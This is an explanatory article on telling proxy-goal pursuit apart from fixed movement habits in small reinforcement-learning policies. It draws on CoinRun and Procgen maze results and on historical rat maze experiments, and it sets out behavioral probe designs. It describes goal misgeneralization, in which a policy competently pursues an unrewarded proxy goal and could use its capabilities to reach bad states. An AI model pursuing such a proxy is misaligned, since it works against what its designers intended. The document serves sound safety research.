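# Behavioral tests that separate pursuit of a proxy goal from a fixed movement habit in small policies

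## What might a policy have learned when it keeps going to the wrong place?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in situations it never met in training, but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past chasms, saws and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a system on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The character still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin too and continued to the end of the level.

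The program may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned to run right. Both descriptions fit every frame of the recording, but they imply different behavior in a level where the route to the end goes left for a while. Finding out which is correct requires changing the route, the start or the target and watching what the character does. Psychologists once used the same approach to answer this question about rats in mazes.

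### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program using reward, a number that the environment returns as the program acts. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to an action. Here the policy is usually a small neural network. The training distribution is the range of situations used in training (levels with the coin at the right end), and the test distribution is the range used to test the finished policy (levels with the coin anywhere). Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from those estimates, but only the actor moves the character, so a high estimate from the critic is at best indirect evidence about where the character will go.

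A proxy goal is an outcome that coincided with reward in training and that the policy may pursue instead of the rewarded one. For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They don't define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a broader definition that covers any learning system. They call behavior "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as performing some task well, and they require that the system could also have performed the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. They say explicitly that the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

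The label therefore doesn't establish whether a policy is pursuing a proxy goal or following a fixed movement habit. A character that runs right by rote does very well at reaching the end of the level, so its behavior counts as consistent with that goal. The mathematics also allows either description. In these papers a reward function assigns a number to each step, given the state before, the action and the state after, so "one point for every step to the right" is a valid reward function. Langosco and colleagues list "directional proxies" (move right) and "location proxies" (go to the upper right corner) side by side as forms of the same failure. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, come closer to this distinction when they note that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut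 policies. Which of the two a particular network has learned is an empirical question.

### The two games

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or has used 1,000 time steps. The policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image centered on the character, so the far end of a long level may be out of view at the start.

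The maze comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, the first of which was CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released the suite in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a randomly generated maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells to find one piece of cheese. In the ordinary game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training and placed it at random during testing. They also trained a series of networks with the cheese somewhere inside a larger corner region. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analyzed the internals of one network from that series, which had been trained with the cheese always within the top-right five-by-five squares.

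Mini and colleagues report that the mouse always starts at the bottom left. The image shows the whole maze, with padding around smaller ones, so the corner is visible from the first step, unlike the end of a CoinRun level. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. When the cheese is away from the corner, the paths to the cheese and the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Because there are no loops, an experimenter who blocks the path to the corner with a new wall makes the corner unreachable, unless they open another path at the same time.

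### Four explanations of one run

Suppose a mouse has learned to reach cheese in the top-right corner, and it still heads there when the cheese is elsewhere. At least four things could cause this behavior.

The mouse might be replaying a memorized sequence of moves that worked before. The networks of Langosco and colleagues are feedforward, meaning that each action depends only on the current picture, so they cannot count steps. They would have to memorize a sequence as a chain in which each picture triggers a move that leads to the next picture. Agents do memorize when they have few training levels. In the original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on only 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and about 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the better of their two networks solved 98% of both. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000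 levels, so it is unlikely that their agents simply memorized them all. In any case, they class memorization as a failure of capability, because an agent that knows only one path cannot find its way after leaving it.

A second candidate is a movement rule, a fixed link from features of the present situation to a direction of travel. "Keep going right, and jump whatever is in the way" would be enough for CoinRun. An example for mazes is the compass rule: go right if the cell to the right is free, otherwise go up. A baseline in the Procgen paper suggests how far such crude rules can get. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the observations masked out. On the hard setting, these blind policies still averaged 5 points out of 10 in CoinRun and 4 out of 10 in the ordinary maze, where the cheese is placed randomly. Since a coin is worth 10 points,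 they completed roughly half of the CoinRun levels. A rule that takes the obstacles into account should do better.

The mouse might also have learned to approach a visual cue wherever it appears in the picture. The intended cue is the cheese. In CoinRun, the cue could be the coin or the wall behind it, and Langosco and colleagues give "navigating towards a tall, left-facing wall" as an alternative description of what their agent does.

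Finally, the policy may have learned a location goal, which means it chooses whichever movements lead to a particular place. If that place is the corner, the policy moves right and up only because those moves lead there in the usual mazes.

A grid of twelve cells is enough to show why training doesn't choose among these. S is the start, o the cheese and # a wall:

```
     A  B  C  D
3    .  .  #  o
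2    .  #  .  .
1    S  .  .  #
```

The only path to the cheese goes right, right, up, right, up, and at least four different policies would produce these moves. The mouse could have memorized them as a list. It could be following the compass rule, going right from A1 to C1, up because there is a wall at D1, right because D2 is free, and up because it has reached the edge of the grid. It could always take the free step that ends closest to the cheese in a straight line (from A1 it chooses B1 over A2 because B1 is slightly closer to D3). Or it could have a location goal at D3 and take this path because there is no other. The actions and reward are the same in all four cases. Since training adjusts the network based on actions and rewards, a thousand more runs of this maze would not favor any of the four.

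With many mazes the tie is less perfect. A single list of moves no longer suffices, and the bare compass rule fails in any maze where the way to the corner first bends left or down. A network that solves those mazes has therefore learned at least a more elaborate movement rule, though it need not have learned a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the tie precisely for pairs of goals. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Including a few levels that do separate the goals may not be enough either. They prove that if the share of separating levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), then some policy counts as near-optimal in training and still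 pursues the proxy at deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen. As Shah and colleagues note, which policy training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it finds most readily) and on chance, including the random numbers from which training starts.

Small changes to the grid can make the explanations predict different paths. If C2 becomes a wall and D1 is opened, a policy following the compass rule moves right three times and up twice to reach the corner, while one blindly replaying the memorized list bumps into the new wall once and stops one cell short, at D2.

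Another test restores the original grid and moves the cheese to B3, at the end of the side passage on the left. A mouse drawn to the cheese turns upward at the first step and finds it. The memorized list, the compass rule and the location goal all still lead to D3. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization by moving the reward, but on this grid that change eliminates only one of the four candidates. It doesn't rule out cues in general, because a cue that stays at the corner, such as the meeting of two outer walls, would still draw the mouse there.

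Separating the compass rule from the location goal requires a different route. The new maze has no cheese, adds a wall at C2, keeps the wall at D1 and opens C3. The corner is still five steps away, but the path is now up, up, right, right, right. A mouse with a location goal at D3 takes this path. A mouse following the compass rule goes to C1 and gets stuck there, with walls to the right and above.

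### Isn't every frozen network a habit?

One objection to distinguishing goals from habits is that, once training stops, a feedforward network is a fixed function from pictures to action probabilities, which one could in principle print as an enormous table. In that sense, everything the network does, including flawless pathfinding, is a fixed link from situation to action. Memory doesn't change this much. Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a network that had a memory unit, and that network is also a fixed function, from the history of pictures to an action.

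All of this is true, but it concerns how the network stores its behavior, and the question was what the behavior depends on. Write the action as $a = f(m, x)$, where $m$ is the layout of the maze and $x$ is the mouse's position. For the compass rule, $f$ depends on only one cell of $m$, the one to the right of $x$. For a location goal at a place $g$, $f$ returns the first step of the path from $x$ to $g$ through $m$, so any cell of the maze might affect the action. Both are fixed functions that could be stored in a table, but the change of route in the small grid separates them at the first move. The two cells next to the mouse, A2 and B1, are still free, and everything that changed is at least two columns away. The compass rule still gives "right", while the location goal now gives "up".

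The word "habit" therefore needs a narrower sense. A contextual habit links features of the present situation to an action, regardless of where the action leads. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar line in their formal definition, which contrasts goal-directed agents with "devices", which are lookup tables from observations to actions. The contrast depends on limiting what the device observes. In their gridworld, it observes only whether the next cell in the direction of its last move is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. If the device observed the entire grid, its table could contain a perfect pathfinder, and the definition would no longer separate devices from goal-directed agents.

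The narrower sense comes in degrees. A rule can depend on two cells, ten cells, or the general shape of the corridors, and a rule that uses enough of the maze in the right way is a way of finding the path to the corner. A network can have a location goal in the sense used here without containing a map or an explicit search, as long as its actions change with the route, the start or the target so that they still lead to the place. A fixed function can also serve more than one end. Mini and colleagues report that their network, with its weights unchanged, goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

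The distinction helps predict what the policy will do when the environment changes. A policy with a location goal should make new movements toward the old place, while one with a habit should repeat its old movements, wherever they now lead. Two well-placed walls can keep a mouse that follows the compass rule out of the corner, even if another path is open. If the mouse has a location goal, walls will keep it out only when they block every path. This difference affects how well an argument by Langosco and colleagues applies. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially worse than plain incompetence because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one risks only accidents. The argument is strongest for a policy that finds new routes to the wrong place. It also applies to some extent to a habit, since a character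 that merely runs right may still clear every obstacle and reach the end of the level, whatever is now there.

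## How did experiments on rats separate places from movement habits?

Psychologists had much the same argument about rats in the 1930s and 1940s. They agreed that a hungry rat that finds food at the same spot in a maze every day soon runs there with few mistakes, but they had two main accounts of what the rat had learned. Clark Hull thought it had learned responses to stimuli. In his account, each time the rat turns right at a junction and then eats, the sight and feel of the junction become more strongly linked to the right turn, until the junction triggers the turn automatically. To keep human purposes out of the explanation, Hull advised his readers to regard the animal as a "completely self-maintaining robot". Edward Tolman thought the rat had learned how the parts of its surroundings relate to each other, including where the food is, and could use this knowledge to choose movements it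 had never practiced. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), a historical review, traces the decade of maze experiments that followed.

The two accounts were hard to separate even in theory. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) conceded that Tolman's earlier writings had implicitly defined "this rat expects food at location L" in a way that his opponents could accept. Under that definition, a hungry rat expects food at L if, when returned to a path it was trained on, it runs down the path. A follower of Hull would agree that the rat does this but would call it a response tendency.

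They therefore redefined what it means for a rat to expect food at L. The rat is hungry and back on a path it has trained on, but the path is now blocked. Of the other paths available, one points directly to L. Under these conditions, the rat expects food at L if and only if it runs down that path. They compared this to a person who believes there is bread in the kitchen. No single movement goes with this belief, because what a hungry person does about it depends on where they are. Someone who knew the kitchen only as the end of certain familiar paths would be helpless if those paths were blocked or if they had to start somewhere new. Experimenters can make either change in a maze, and the best-known experiments with a new starting point used a cross-shaped one.

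### The cross-maze

The maze has four arms, north, east, south and west, that meet at a central junction. During training, the rat always starts in the south arm and finds food at the end of the west arm. A barrier closes the north arm, so the open part of the maze forms a T and the rat has to turn left to reach the food. After some days of training, the experimenter starts the rat in the north arm and closes the south arm instead. If the rat has learned to turn left, it will end up in the east arm. A rat that has learned where the food is will go to the west arm, which requires a right turn, a movement that never led to food during training.

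This test run is a probe trial. Psychologists call the two outcomes response learning, which is a contextual habit, and place learning, which corresponds to a location goal.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported the first cross-maze experiment in a second paper from 1946. It compared how quickly rats learned two tasks and had no probe trial. All the rats started from two opposite arms. For the response group, the experimenters moved the food between trials so that a right turn always led to it. For the place group, the food stayed in one arm, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm. The criterion was ten errorless trials in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the place group reached it, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his co-authors concluded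 that rats can acquire both a disposition to make a particular turn and a disposition to orient toward the goal, but that the second is simpler and more primitive.

Two years later, Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan reached the opposite conclusion. They trained rats from a single start to a single food arm, so that going to a place and making a turn would both lead to the food. The room was uniform except for one landmark, a reflecting disc just outside the maze. For the probe trial, they moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that used the disc to locate the food should have switched arms, but most made their usual turn.

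Even a rat that switched arms in this version might only have learned to run toward the disc, which is also a stimulus-response link. Later experimenters therefore put many objects around the maze, kept them in place, and moved the rat's starting point instead.

Other laboratories adopted these designs in the 1940s and 1950s, but some found that rats were mainly place learners and others that they were mainly response learners. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the experiments and argued that rats are not by nature either one. "A rat in a maze will use all relevant cues," he wrote, and how much each kind of cue matters depends on how much of it is available and on the animal's senses. Rats can use furniture, windows and lamps to distinguish the arms of a maze, but in a room with almost no such cues, the turn is the most reliable thing to learn. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts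 that rats generally favored places in rooms with many visible objects and turns in rooms with few or none, which accounts for a good part of the conflict. In a more recent experiment, adding objects to the room even slowed rats down on a task that only a consistent turn could solve, possibly because the objects drew them back to the place where they had last eaten.

The balance also depends on trial spacing and stress. Rats learn places quickly when trials are about 30 seconds apart and more slowly when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, while the opposite holds for turns. Stress, such as from restraint or the smell of a predator, favors turns. A single probe result therefore shows how particular rats behaved in one room after one kind of training, not what rats learn in general.

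### What changes with more training

Whether rats went to the old place or repeated their turn depended heavily on the amount of training. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats in a cross maze, where they always started from the same arm and made the same turn to the food. They probed the rats from the opposite arm after 28 trials, spread over a week, and again after another 28. Whyte reports that significantly more of the control rats went to the old place than repeated their turn on the first probe, and that significantly more repeated their turn on the second. Chang and Gold found the same shift in 2003 with probes after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. Five of their six rats went to the old place on the first probe, and the majority repeated the turn on all the later ones.

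Hull's theory predicts at least the second half of this, since a habit should get stronger with each rewarded repetition. Tolman had expected something similar. In 1948 he suggested that repeating one path too often leaves an animal with a narrow "strip-map", which works for the usual route but doesn't help with shortcuts or new starting points.

Packard and McGaugh also infused lidocaine, a local anesthetic, into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus shortly before a probe, as *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes. Lidocaine briefly inactivates the surrounding tissue, so the rats learned with an intact brain and lacked one region only during the test. On the early probe, rats without a working hippocampus preferred neither the old place nor the old turn. Inactivating the caudate nucleus made little difference, and the rats still went to the old place.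 On the late probe, inactivating the hippocampus made little difference, and the rats repeated their old turn. Rats without a working caudate nucleus went to the old place instead.

The late result is more informative. After 56 trials, an untreated rat behaved as if it had learned only a turn. But the rats with an inactive caudate nucleus had received no extra training about places, so they must still have had what they learned about the food's location in the first week. The habit had taken control of behavior without erasing the earlier learning. Both kinds of learning can therefore exist in one animal, and a probe shows only which of them controls the choice at that point in training. The early result also shows that the habit takes time to form. If it had formed by 28 trials, the rats without a working hippocampus should have followed it.

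The shift is common but not universal. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, one group of researchers blocked it by giving rats a second memory problem to solve throughout training. Some studies have found it only in male rats, with the preference of females depending on their estrogen levels. (Psychologists also use "habit" for behavior that continues after its reward has lost its value, a property that none of these probes measure.)

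### Place or direction?

A third possibility, that the rats learned a compass direction, complicates the results. If the food is always in the west arm and a rat starts from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others, it always reaches the same place, but it also always goes west at the junction. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed out in 1949 that Tolman's place group could have succeeded by learning this direction and nothing about the food's location. In the terms used for policies, the rats may have had a movement rule.

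The standard probe, which starts the rat from the opposite arm, also fails to separate place from direction. A rat that goes to where the food used to be is moving in the same direction that led to food before, so the probe shows only whether the rat repeats its turn. Distinguishing place from direction requires moving the whole maze within the room, so that the old direction no longer leads to the old place.

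The rat in the table below has learned to start from the south arm and turn left into the west arm. Shifting the maze west means moving it by its own width, so that the east arm ends where the west arm used to end. In the last row, the experimenters also rotate the maze a quarter turn, so that the two open arms point north and south.

| Change before the probe | If the rat learned a left turn | If it learned to go west | If it learned the place |
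|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the north arm | east arm | west arm | west arm |
| Shift the maze west, start from the south arm | west arm | west arm | east arm |
| Shift the maze west, start from the north arm | east arm | west arm | east arm |
| Shift the maze and turn it by a quarter | arm on the left | no prediction | arm on the right |

Because the rat has only two arms to choose from, at least two of the three explanations predict the same choice on any single probe. Telling all three apart therefore takes at least two different probes.

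Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews used four maze positions in the room and moved the maze between two of them while training each rat. For some groups, only one of the turn, the direction and the place stayed the same across the two positions. For others, two or all three stayed the same. The group that could rely only on the place made significantly more errors than any other. The groups with a constant direction made the fewest. Skinner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2003, when most of their place-only rats never reached the criterion of 18 correct trials out of 20.

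Whyte ran all four probes in the table in a cross-maze filled with cloudy water. Thirty-three rats learned to swim from a fixed starting point and make one turn to reach a platform hidden just below the surface. After 16 trials, and again after 64, Whyte removed the platform and tracked each rat for 60 seconds.

The rats showed little sign of place learning in the two probes where only place learning predicted a particular arm. When Whyte shifted the maze without rotating it, four of the eight rats first entered the arm at the old place on the early probe, but all eight spent more time in the other arm. On the late probe, all eight entered the other arm first. When Whyte rotated the maze 90 degrees, eight of nine rats repeated their turn on the early probe, and all nine did so on the late probe.

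In the group that started from the opposite arm of an unmoved maze, six of eight rats first repeated their trained turn on the early probe. On the late probe, seven of eight went to the arm where the platform had been. That arm also lay in the trained direction, so the rats could have switched from response learning to either place learning or direction learning. Whyte tested another group from the opposite side of a shifted maze, where the trained direction and the old place were in different arms. On the late probe, this group's first choices were evenly split, but the rats spent more time in the arm that lay in the trained direction. Direction therefore explains the results of both groups better than place does.

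*Place vs. Response Learning* reports several water-maze studies in which rats began with response learning and then shifted to place learning, the reverse of what Packard and McGaugh found on dry land. It suggests that the stress of swimming may explain the early preference for turns. If any of these studies tested rats only from the opposite arm of an unmoved maze, the rats could equally have shifted to learning a direction rather than a place.

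### Did the rats know the maze had moved?

Rats that can learn places may still fail to learn one when the maze shifts, perhaps because they don't notice the shift. If two starting points are side by side and face the same way, the room looks similar from both, and a rat that can't tell them apart can't know whether the food is on its left or its right.

Skinner and colleagues tested this idea by rotating the maze between trials as well as moving it, which made the two starting points easier to distinguish. The rats then learned the place task as quickly as the turn and direction tasks. Whyte found the same contrast in a second water-maze experiment, in which rats had up to 136 trials to get 18 out of 20 right. One of eight rats learned the place task when the maze only shifted between its two positions, compared with all eight when it was also rotated.

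Recordings from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, fit this explanation. In several studies, researchers shifted an apparatus 33 to 120 centimeters within a room, and most of these cells kept firing at the same spot on the apparatus. When researchers rotated the distant landmarks instead, the firing locations rotated too. Whyte notes, though, that few of these recordings come from rats that were solving a spatial problem.

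Success on the turned maze is also ambiguous, because a rat could succeed by learning two habits, such as "facing north, turn right" and "facing east, turn left", without knowing where the platform is. Whyte found no sign of place learning when probing rats on a turned maze in the first experiment, which makes this explanation more plausible for the second experiment. Two such habits would also have been enough for Tolman's original place group, whose two starting points were on opposite sides of the room and presumably easy to tell apart.

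A probe from a new starting point avoids this problem, because the rat has no stored turn for it. If the probe also puts the old place and the old direction in different arms, it rules out a learned direction. Tolman's place group had neither kind of probe.

### The shifted pool

Corridors may themselves encourage rats to learn turns and directions, and the Morris water task has none. A rat swims in an open round pool of cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. The platform stays in the same place in the room, while the rat's starting point varies. In 1981 Richard Morris showed that rats learn to swim fairly directly to the platform from any of the starting points. When he took the platform away, they spent most of their time in the quarter of the pool where it had been. The task became a standard measure of place learning.

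In a 2007 experiment that Whyte summarizes, Derek Hamilton and his colleagues trained rats to swim to a platform in a pool from several starting points. They then removed the platform and, for some rats, shifted the pool so that the platform's old position in the room lay in the opposite quarter of the pool. These rats swam in the direction that had been correct in training, rather than to the old position, and searched at the usual distance from the wall. Hamilton's team concluded that the rats used distant objects in the room to set a direction and the pool wall to judge distance.

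Because the rats started from several points, they can't have been following a single fixed heading like "go west". They needed either a separate heading for each start or some knowledge of where the platform was within the pool. A follower of Tolman could reasonably call that knowledge place learning, with the place measured from the pool wall instead of the room. But the experiment rules out that the rats were heading for a fixed point in the room, which is how most people had understood the task.

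Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, tested how general this preference was and what would make rats choose the exact place in the room. When they made the pool walls transparent, so that the wall was no longer a prominent cue, rats preferred the platform's old position in the room. In a follow-up the next year, rats showed the preference for place after 12 training trials but began to favor the direction after as few as 24. Transparent walls didn't help the rats in Whyte's second experiment, where all but one in the shifted maze had trouble learning the place.

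The transparent pool results suggest another explanation for the shift with training that Packard and McGaugh reported. Their early probes couldn't separate a place from a direction, so their rats may have switched from following a direction to repeating a turn, which Skinner and colleagues considered likely. Both lines of work indicate that behavior can change from one solution to another during training while the reward and the correct route stay the same, but they don't establish that the first solution is always a place.

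The same uncertainty applies to any experiment in which the maze or pool stayed put. *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation* points out that swimming in a learned direction can look exactly like swimming to a precise position in the room unless the experimenter does something like moving the pool. Researchers had usually assumed that rats too young to be weaned solve the water task by finding the platform's precise position. Many older "place" results may therefore be direction results, but we can't tell which ones from the records because nobody moved the apparatus.

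### The sunburst maze

The other way to test whether a rat has learned a location is to block its familiar route. Tolman and colleagues built a maze to fit their new definition of expecting food at a location. Fifty-six rats learned a roundabout route to food. They crossed a round table, went through a short walled alley, turned left, then right twice, and ran along a final straight path. After only five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Twelve were six feet long, and the other six were shorter because the room was too small. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

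The rats first tried the blocked alley, then explored the table and went a short way down several of the new paths. Three never chose a path. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. An even spread over the 12 long paths would have put four or five rats on each. Only 9% chose path 9 or 10, the two closest to the blocked alley, where rats with a habit of going through the alley should have gone. The second most popular choice was path 1, at the edge of the fan, with nine rats.

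The only lamp in the room stood just behind the food, so a rat that had learned to run toward the light would also have taken path 6. Tolman and colleagues gave two replies to this objection. First, the rats had faced the lamp directly on the final path in training, but saw it at an angle of 50 degrees from path 6, so the stimulus was different. Second, if the rats were approaching anything that looked roughly like the old view of the lamp, many should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the lamp looked much the same. Only five rats chose either path. Tolman and colleagues accepted that the lamp helped the rats work out where they were, but denied that the rats were simply running toward it.

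The second reply also creates a problem for their own explanation. The paths looked alike and were only ten degrees apart, so a rat with a rough idea of where the food was should sometimes have picked a neighboring path, and the choices should have clustered around path 6. The psychologists Gentry, Brown and Kaplan first made this point in 1947, and Kim (2022) takes it up in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*. Either the rats had a remarkably precise sense of direction or the peak at path 6 was partly luck.

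The replications make it more likely that the original result came from luck or some unnoticed detail of the set-up. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took path 9 or 10. The extra length wasn't responsible, because Birch and Korn used the short paths in 1958 and also failed to get the result. Only seven of their 12 rats made a final choice within six minutes, and none chose paths 5 to 7. They also counted every time a rat put its whole body onto a path, and more than half of these entries were onto the four paths around the blocked alley.

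Tolman and colleagues had predicted that more training would lead more rats to take the shortcut. Gentry's team gave their rats nine additional trials, and again none took path 6, while 30% took path 9 or 10. Birch and Korn gave 20 additional trials, which increased the lamp's influence but didn't produce the shortcut.

Five or fourteen runs might be too few for a rat to learn where the food is, so in 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee used a maze in which they could count mistakes. Eighty rats ran it once a day for 11 days, and by the end they averaged 0.35 wrong turns per run. The experimenters then blocked the route and opened ten new paths. Just over half the rats (52.5%) took one of the two paths closest to the blocked one, both of which led away from the food. Only 5% took the path that pointed toward the food. So these rats knew their route well, but when it was blocked, most started along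 a path next to it.

The lamp may not explain the original result either. Rats still preferred the paths near the alley when Gentry, Brown and Kaplan moved the lamp to the far side, and again in a separate test with a much brighter bulb. The lamp did matter in a virtual copy of the maze that Wilson and Wilson built for human participants in 2018. With a light at the goal, 20% of participants chose path 6, making it the most popular choice. With even lighting and no lamp, only one of 20 participants chose it, while seven chose path 9 or 10.

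In 1967 Young and colleagues found another way to get a result like Tolman's. They enclosed the maze so that the rats couldn't see out and use the lamp as a landmark, and the rats still preferred the paths on the food's side. But the training route had one left turn and two right turns, so the rats might have just acquired a stronger tendency to go right. When the experimenters trained another group on a route with two left and two right turns, the preference disappeared. Without a view of the room, though, these rats had little to learn a location from, so the experiment favored learning turns over learning a location.

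Kim concludes that the evidence from this maze favors response learning, and adds that psychology textbooks report Tolman's result without the failed replications. None of the researchers who failed to repeat the result explained why 19 rats had taken path 6 in Tolman's experiment. Kim doesn't argue that animals never learn locations, and cites a 2020 study in which wild bats flew home along direct routes they had apparently never taken before. But the bats might have been steering by a landmark the researchers didn't know about.

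## How is each behavioral test run on a trained policy?

Researchers can run most of the tests on a small policy that they ran on rats. They can start it somewhere new, move it partway through a run, block its usual route, or put it in a maze unlike any from training. They can also freeze the trained network's weights so that it doesn't learn during the test, as a rat would.

### Testing a subject that no longer learns

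*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment in which rats and people looked for a hidden goal in an open maze. The researchers changed the maze's layout between trials. The goal stayed in one place, while the starting point varied. The researchers compared the subjects with three kinds of learning program. A model-based program stores which places connect and searches for a route, so it can adjust to a new layout right away. A model-free program stores only how good each action is in each place, and it needs many trials before a change affects its choices at distant starting points. A program that uses a successor representation stores which places it tends to visit later, and it adjusts faster than the model-free program but more slowly than the model-based one.

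A frozen network doesn't learn from one trial to the next, so speed of adjustment can't be used to test it. The experimenter can run any number of probes without the policy learning that the reward has gone. But the policy also can't learn about a new wall by bumping into it, so the wall has to be visible when the policy makes its choice. In the Procgen maze, the whole layout is in view. In CoinRun, though, even a policy whose goal is a location at the end of the level would fail if a barrier beyond the edge of the picture made it necessary to turn back.

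Because the networks of Langosco and colleagues see only the current frame, their action probabilities in a maze depend only on the layout, the cheese and the mouse's position. An experimenter can therefore describe a policy's behavior in that maze completely by putting the mouse on every free square and recording the probabilities. Mini and colleagues did this and drew an arrow on each square pointing in the direction the policy favors. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) also reset the mouse to every valid position, but to collect training data.

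### Equifinality: starting from everywhere

For an equifinality test, the experimenter varies the start, keeps the layout fixed and records where the runs end. A policy with a location goal should end up in the same place from different starts, even though it needs different moves to get there. In this small maze, S is the usual start and T is the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be:

```
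     A  B  C  D  E
5    .  .  .  #  T
4    .  #  #  #  .
3    .  #  .  .  .
2    .  #  .  #  #
1    S  .  .  .  .
```

The maze contains no cheese, because cheese might attract the mouse and would end the run. The usual route takes eight steps: right twice, up twice, right twice, up twice.

The simplest measure is the share of starts from which the mouse reaches T. There are 16 possible starts besides T. Eight lie on the usual route, and from these the mouse only has to go right or up. From each of the other eight, the first step has to be left or down. A policy that can only handle the usual route could score 50%, so it's better to report the two groups separately.

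The score also needs a step limit. These policies sample their actions, and every action has a nonzero probability, so in a connected maze the mouse will eventually reach every square, including T, no matter what it has learned. A mouse that moves to a random open neighboring square at every step takes 184 steps on average to get from S to T. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, allowed 200 steps in their 8-by-8 mazes. With that limit, the random mouse would reach the corner of the small maze above in more than half its runs.

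*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter limit of 1.5 times the shortest path. The agent in that paper was a language model, much larger than the policies discussed here, but the limit works for any agent on a grid. It gives the mouse 12 steps from S, enough to step into a wrong corridor and back out twice. The random mouse reaches T within 12 steps in about 1.5% of runs. The experimenter has to recompute the limit for every start, since a mouse that starts next to T should need one step.

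Because the Procgen games are deterministic apart from the policy's own choices, the experimenter can calculate the success rate of a one-frame policy exactly, without running it. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of reaching T from square $x$ within $k$ steps. Then

$$p_k(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, p_{k-1}(x_a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability of action $a$ on square $x$, and $x_a$ is the square where that action leaves the mouse (still $x$ if it hits a wall). At T the probability is always 1, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. For a policy with memory, the experimenter would normally estimate the rate from repeated runs instead.

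A second measure is the number of extra steps, or steps taken minus the length of the shortest path. This detects a mouse that moves at random from a new start until it comes across its usual route, then follows it. Langosco and colleagues simulated such a policy to represent a failure of capability. With enough time it can reach the target from many starts, but usually after a long search. Extra steps can be counted only for successful runs, so they mean little without the success rate, since a policy that succeeds only from the easiest starts will look very efficient.

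The experimenter can also measure how long the mouse stays at the target, as Morris did when he removed the platform and watched where the rats swam. This is harder to interpret in a policy, because training episodes ended at the cheese and so never affected what the mouse did after arriving. The mouse may well step off T onto E4. If it has no memory, it will then see the same picture that made it go up to T before, and it will probably go up again. A memoryless policy with a location goal should therefore hover around the target, so the share of remaining steps spent within a square or two of T is a better measure than the time spent exactly on it.

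Staying in a corner is also weak evidence, because a mouse that keeps pressing right or up against the outer walls will stay there too. Pressing against a wall and doing nothing look the same in the record of positions but differ in the record of actions. Extending the maze past the old corner would let such a mouse move on, but the old corner would no longer be a corner, and a mouse that left it might be heading for the new one.

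### Displacement, with and without memory

In a displacement test, the experimenter moves the agent to a different square during a run, or starts it there, without changing anything else. The experimenter records the first move after the displacement, the success rate, and the extra steps counted from the new square. The control is an undisturbed run that passes through the same square.

If a maze policy takes only the current frame as input, moving the mouse to a new square mid-run is the same test as starting it there. The picture of the mouse on C5 is the same whether the mouse started there, walked there or was put there by the experimenter, so the action probabilities are the same too. Testing every starting square therefore also covers every square the experimenter could move the mouse to.

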